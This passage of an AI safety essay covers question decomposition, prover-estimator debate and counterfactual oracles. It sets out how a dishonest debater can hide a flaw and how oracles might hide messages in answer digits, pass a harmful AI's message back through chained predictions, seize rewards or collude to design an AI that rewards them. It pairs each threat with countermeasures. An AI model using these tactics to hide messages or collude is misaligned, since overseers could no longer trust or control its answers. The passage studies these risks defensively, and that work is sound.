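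Hu and colleagues did better by having the model first solve "stepping stones", which are easier problems related to the main one. For example, before answering a question about rotating a circle of six coins, the model solved the same question for four coins. On average, stepping stones made almost no difference to scores on the two easier problem sets, but they raised the score on the hardest from 69.8% to 72.8%. Using only the best stepping stone for each problem improved success by 13% on average. The researchers could identify the best ones only by checking answers to the main problem, so someone asking an oracle a new question would not know which to choose. They also assumed that the model's solutions to the stepping stones were correct, without checking them.

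Training a model to ask good subquestions may not need many known answers. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a small model to verify claims by asking questions about the evidence. When the share of training claims with a known verdict rose from 10% to 100%, the average score on familiar kinds of claim stayed between 84.6 and 86.3. This is encouraging for counterfactual oracles, which receive few scores. On the harder test, which used long evidence, choosing a varied set of training claims mattered more, raising the score from 58.2 to 62.5.

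*Recursive Language Models* (2025) comes closer to iterated amplification. A model stores a long text outside its prompt, writes code to examine it and calls itself on short extracts. The researchers recorded a large model doing this and trained a much smaller model on the records, which improved the smaller model substantially. In iterated amplification, the teacher would be a person using the model being trained, rather than a larger model.

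The records contained many errors. In 16% of turns, the large model misused the command for giving a final answer, and the researchers filtered the records before training on them. The recursion was also shallow. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats some of the experiments with other models, notes that the original went down only one level by default. The extracts went to ordinary models that could not call themselves again, so the good results are weak evidence of how well a six-level tree would work.

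### A test with people answering the subquestions

Xu and colleagues tested something closer to evhub's clerk, but with a model splitting the questions. GPT-5-mini broke each question into nearly nine subtasks on average, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, which were a fifth of the total, and the model combined the answers into a final one. The researchers tried this only on questions the model had found difficult, with the following effects on accuracy.

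| Kind of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

These figures come from 122 test questions across eight datasets, so each is based on few answers. People received 48.6% of the subtasks in the fact-finding questions but only 0.5% in the questions about long texts, so their judgement can explain little of the 25-point gain. On the full set of 952 test questions, the best combination of people and model using this method answered 69.2% correctly, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

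The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better on the science questions. In another part of the study, participants saw the model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. A clerk who relies on an oracle's subanswers may be equally poor at spotting the wrong ones.

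### Debates that follow one branch

Debate also avoids working through the whole tree. Two AI systems argue about an answer, pursuing only one disputed subclaim at each level until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. In a tree with 19,531 claims, they would take six steps, and the person would judge only the final claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness that Barnes described in this method in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. For example, a debater might claim that a number with hundreds of digits is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both sides that the number is not prime, so at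 least one of these claims is false. But identifying a false claim requires finding a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

Their protocol no longer asks the opponent to find the false claim. It works roughly as follows.

1. One AI, the prover, answers the question, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover splits the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability.
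3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. At each step, the prover gains if it has correctly identified an error in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator loses the same amount. The possible rewards grow as the debate approaches the person's verdict.

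Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick again, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against any dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. The bound on computation grows steeply with the number of subclaims at each step, q. It contains the factor q · 2³ᵠ, which is 128 for two subclaims and 163,840 for five. Splitting a question into a few parts at a time therefore takes much less computation, even if it requires more levels.

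An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · e of changing. For example, an argument might conclude that most studies of a drug find that it works, because two-thirds of them do. Its ρ is 4, however many studies there are, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. In a 100-step proof where every step has to be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion worthless.

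The protocol rejects a correct argument that has no stable version. This is the safer error, but it excludes some questions that people would want to ask. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a new definition of stability because the main theorem in an earlier version of the theory was wrong.

They contain theorems but no experiments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on stability and proposes another protocol. It also notes that experiments with language models have given some evidence that debate helps limited judges check other models' answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but warns that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. evhub's scorer could have the same biases if it used a language model to compare two answers.

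### Which questions split cleanly

Questions with an established procedure are the easiest to split. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a 2025 survey, recommends that people design the split themselves when a task has known steps in a clear order, such as the design, coding, review and testing stages of software development. The street-lamp question also has a known procedure, since its answer is the cost divided by the yearly savings. A fixed procedure is less suitable when each case needs different steps.

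People should also be able to check each part before they need the next one. Facts from separate documents meet this condition, as does the file that causes a known crash. The two halves of a password do not, because a login page checks only the whole password.

The conclusion should hold even if the answer to one subquestion is wrong. A question about the overall weight of evidence from many studies is therefore safer to split than one that depends on a long chain of estimates, unless a computer can check every step.

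When a model splits some questions, the subquestions miss what the original was meant to find out, which is why the method failed to detect deception. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a conversation in which an AI might have been acting deceptively, it produced subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as checking whether the gardening advice was sound. None of the subtasks addressed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers would not have helped. Xu and colleagues suggest writing instructions for such tasks that keep the model focused on the original question when it splits it.

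## Questions that could carry harmful messages from the predicted future

Some of the most useful contest entries ask a counterfactual oracle to predict text that people would write after an erasure. cousin_it proposed predicting a message to one's past self, and warned in the same comment in the *Contest* thread that a harmful AI might write that message. The warning earned $150, the largest of the smaller prizes.

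Suppose a research group asks an oracle on 1 March to predict the message it will write on 8 March. In the erased case, a harmful AI takes over the group's computers on 5 March and writes the message, so an accurate oracle predicts the AI's text. In the read case, the group sees that text on 1 March. It might look like a breakthrough but describe how to build the harmful AI, which would then arrive days early. The oracle could cause this harm just by predicting accurately, without trying to manipulate anyone.

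An AI that controls the scoring could also influence a numerical answer. Wei Dai calls this "reward takeover" in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, and notes that an unfriendly government could do it too. Armstrong suggested that the oracle could hide a message in the later digits of its answer. For a share price equally likely to be $40 or $60, the best answer, $50, has an expected squared error of 100, and adding hundreds of digits after the sixth decimal place raises this by about 10⁻¹². If there is a one-in-a-billion chance of an AI that would fix the price to match an answer containing its message, including the message lowers the expected error by about 10⁻⁷. People can prevent this by accepting only answers in whole dollars.

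*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same danger for language models that predict future documents. A harmful AI would only have to publish research designed to mislead people who read a prediction of that research, and even a rough prediction might do damage. The paper concludes that predicting the future is safe only if harmful AI is unlikely anyway.

### How a message travels back

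One oracle can carry a message back only as far as its prediction horizon. In cousin_it's "bucket chain", oracles with overlapping horizons pass the message further back. Armstrong's example has two oracles that run a day apart, each predicting two days ahead. The table adds a third oracle to show how the chain continues, with a harmful AI due at noon on Thursday.

| People ask the oracle | Scoring | AI arrives if people don't read this answer | AI arrives if they do |
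|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday noon | Friday noon | Thursday noon | Wednesday evening |
| Tuesday noon | Thursday noon | Wednesday evening | Tuesday evening |
| Monday noon | Wednesday noon | Tuesday evening | Monday evening |

Thursday's AI has a day to influence how Wednesday's oracle is scored. It offers the oracle a perfect score if the hidden answer contains a message that would lead readers to build a harmful AI on Wednesday evening.

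Tuesday's oracle would be safe by itself, because the original AI arrives just as the oracle's horizon ends. But if the draw erases Tuesday's answer, people will probably still read Wednesday's. Reading it produces an AI on Wednesday evening, in time to make Tuesday's oracle the same offer. The same then happens to Monday's oracle, and so on back through the overlapping horizons.

### What the argument needs

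The chain requires a harmful AI to arise within the horizon in the erased case and to be powerful enough to control the target or the reward. Armstrong therefore argued that the chain can make a harmful AI arrive sooner but cannot create one. It could still affect which kind of AI arises. If both friendly and harmful AIs are possible, and only the harmful ones would send messages, the chain makes a harmful one more likely.

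The AI must also be willing to help a version of itself in a world it will never see, because it exists in the erased case but people act on its message only in the read case. Wei Dai compared this to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, they would have given you $10,000, provided they had predicted that you would pay on tails. An AI that cares only about the future of its own world would refuse to pay, and it would not send the message for the same reason. The oracle doesn't need this unusual reasoning, since its reward comes in the erased case.

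The answer must be long enough to carry the message, and people must act on it quickly. If an AI arrives after the previous oracle's horizon has ended, it cannot reward that oracle, so the chain breaks.

Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem that doesn't require a message. In Wei Dai's "Consequentialist" entry, the oracle picks from a list of courses of action. If one would stop a harmful AI and another would let that AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle picks the second.

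cousin_it concluded that people should not use high-bandwidth counterfactual oracles at all, and submitted this as a separate entry. The danger would be especially great if researchers relied on oracles to build a safe AI. They would lose that help in the erased case, which makes a harmful AI more likely in the very world the oracle predicts.

Wei Dai thought this "too categorical", because using oracles might sometimes still be the best option. Suppose researchers face a 10% chance of a harmful AI over the next ten years, spread evenly. If every such AI would send a message that succeeded, twelve one-month questions would add a risk of about 1%. That risk would be worth taking if the answers cut the ten-year risk from 10% to 8%, but not if they cut it only to 9.5%. Wei Dai's position seems better, although nobody knows these probabilities well.

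### Shorter horizons for longer answers

Armstrong suggested allowing longer answers when the horizon is shorter. If an oracle predicts only a few minutes ahead, a harmful AI has to appear, take over and reward the oracle within those minutes. With the same 10% risk over ten years, the chance that the AI arises within a one-hour horizon is about one in a million.

Under this rule, people could ask for a long proof that a computer checks immediately, or for the reply a colleague will send within the hour. For events a year away, they would ask only for a number or a choice from a list. The rule excludes the forum question that won the main prize, because that question needs long answers predicted weeks ahead.

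A short horizon does not help if a harmful AI already exists and is hiding. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns against insisting on an impressive result. Suppose researchers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a full solution to AI alignment this month, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden AI will publish a convincing fake. If an apparent solution appears, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 91%. A question that asks for the month's best posts avoids this problem, but scoring only the months in which someone announces a solution would bring it back.

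People could also ask many short questions in parallel. If each answer has an independent chance p of coming from a harmful AI, they can expect one such answer in about 1/p questions. The total risk therefore grows with the number of questions, even if each one is fairly safe.

### A date that no horizon may cross

People could agree that no oracle's horizon may extend past a certain date. Messages from after that date could then not reach oracles used before it, but a harmful AI that arose before the date could still send one.

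If the date were 1 January, people would have to stop asking 30-day questions in early December, but could ask one-day questions until the end of the month. With a new date every three months, they would be unable to ask 30-day questions for about a third of the year, and could never ask one-year questions.

This rule is easy to check for any one question, but every group with an oracle has to follow it. cousin_it raised this difficulty about a stricter rule, which would allow only short-range oracles with horizons that never overlap. That rule would need worldwide coordination, and people would be tempted to break it to get more power. It would also protect people today only if others kept to it in the future.

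### A pause after an erasure

A less restrictive rule, which cousin_it accepted as a big improvement, is to stop using all oracles for N days after erasing an answer with an N-day horizon. This goes further than the rule against asking a second oracle the same question. If the draw erases Tuesday's answer, nobody asks an oracle anything on Wednesday, so no second message can produce an AI by Wednesday evening. When no answer is erased, people can use oracles as often as they like.

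The pause does not stop a message from travelling back one step, because a harmful AI can still arise without an oracle's help. It also greatly reduces the time people can use the oracles if many of them draw separately. Suppose ten oracles each answer one 30-day question a day, with ε at 1/100. The chance that at least one answer is erased on a given day is 9.6%, so people would have about nine and a half days of answers between 30-day pauses and could use the oracles on only about a quarter of days.

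### One erasure for all oracles

Armstrong's other solution is to reward an oracle only if its own answer and those of all other oracles people would consult within its horizon are erased. Each oracle then predicts a world in which nobody reads any of those answers, so a harmful message cannot pass from one oracle's answer to another's.

With separate draws, all five answers would be erased together too rarely to be practical. If ε is 0.01, the chance is 10⁻¹⁰ per round, or about once in 27 million years at one round a day. A single shared draw erases all five with probability 0.01, or once in 100 days on average. The disadvantage is that people lose all five answers at once.

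Sharing a draw is simple when all the oracles answer on the same day. In Armstrong's example, the oracles answer on different days, so Tuesday's draw would also have to decide whether people may read Wednesday's answer, which has much the same effect as a pause. Combining a shared draw with a pause would make the ten oracles in the earlier example available on 77% of days instead of a quarter.

People still need a complete list of the oracles involved. They can make one for a single company's oracles, but not for those that other groups keep secret.

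### Guarding the reward and checking the answer

Armstrong also suggested shutting down an oracle without a reward if a takeover seems imminent. A harmful AI would then have to seize the shutdown system before it could reward the oracle. Such a seizure may be easier to prevent than an oracle taking over its own shutdown system, but this precaution does not stop the harmful AI from writing text that the oracle predicts.

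*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes checking the answer before anyone reads it. A second copy of the predictor estimates the probability that showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm, but doesn't change the answer. Its output is a single number, which can hold little of a hidden message. But the check works only if the second copy can foresee the effects of a text that a more capable AI may have written.

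### Asking only for statistics

Gurkenglas proposed accepting that some messages will be harmful and limiting their influence. After an erasure, people write a message to send back. The oracle gives a probability distribution over the messages they might write, and a program draws 100 of them. If harmful AIs wrote ten of the 100, someone who read one at random would have a 10% chance of reading a harmful one.

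Instead, the program reports only a statistic, such as how many of the messages sound panicked. It adds random noise to the count, so that changing one message changes the probability of any particular result by only about 1%. Researchers use this method, called differential privacy, to publish statistics about patients without revealing any one person's data. Ten harmful messages could together change a probability by about 10%, since 1.01¹⁰ is 1.105. A result that would otherwise have a 20% chance would still have a chance between 18% and 22%.

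The protection makes this statistic almost worthless. Limiting each message to a 1% effect requires noise with an average size of about 100, as large as the whole range of the count. Drawing more messages does not help if a tenth are still harmful, because the noise must grow in proportion. Gurkenglas also considered letting the harmful messages double or halve a probability, which amounts to one bit of influence. The average noise would then be about 14, which is low enough to distinguish widespread panic from calm but little else.

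Wei Dai objected that this limit would rule out many desirable uses, including all of Wei Dai's entries. A predicted essay or forum post is useful because of its details, and the noise destroys them. Gurkenglas agreed that the noise would completely scramble a list of messages meant for a person to read.

Gurkenglas then suggested asking for future share prices and calculating a trading strategy that would be profitable even if some forecasts were fake. But traders who assumed fewer fakes could use the forecasts more fully and make more money, so competition would reward the least careful traders.

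### Oracles that cooperate directly

Armstrong also warned that oracles might create a harmful AI even if none would otherwise arise. This could happen with just two counterfactual oracles, if separate draws decide whether each one's answer is erased. Each oracle hides in its answer a design for an AI that will reward the other oracle for doing the same. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second's 99% of the time (with ε at 1/100). If they build the AI it describes, that AI rewards the first oracle. The second oracle gains in the same way when its answer is erased.

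A shared draw removes this opportunity, since nobody reads either answer in the cases that earn a reward. But this works only if the oracles know that the draw covers all of them. An oracle that suspects other oracles are outside the draw might still design an AI to find and reward them.

An oracle that considers only the direct effects of its own answer can still give a harmful one. Suppose a second oracle is certain to include a harmful design in its answer, and the first can predict this. The first then expects people to use the design to build an AI that will reward it only for a harmful answer, so it gives one. Armstrong proposed an oracle that works out how others would behave if it gave a fixed, harmless answer, then chooses its real answer as if their behaviour could not change. The second oracle would then gain nothing by offering the first a deal, but it might pretend that its own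 harmful answer was inevitable.

Rubi and Johannes point out that this kind of cooperation could also undo the protection of having an oracle care about only one episode. The oracle might accept a slightly worse score now if its choice indicated that similar oracles would make the same choice and help it in return. Rubi and Johannes suggest having oracles predict a world in which oracles cannot exist, but nobody knows how to train for that, because there is no such world to score the predictions against.

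One contest entrant doubted that AI systems would cooperate without communicating, and proposed testing this by having two isolated oracles play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, telling nine language models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but never at 100%.

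These results make cooperation between similar oracles more plausible, but the test was much easier than hiding an AI design in an answer. The models were told how similar they were and had only two moves. Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players.
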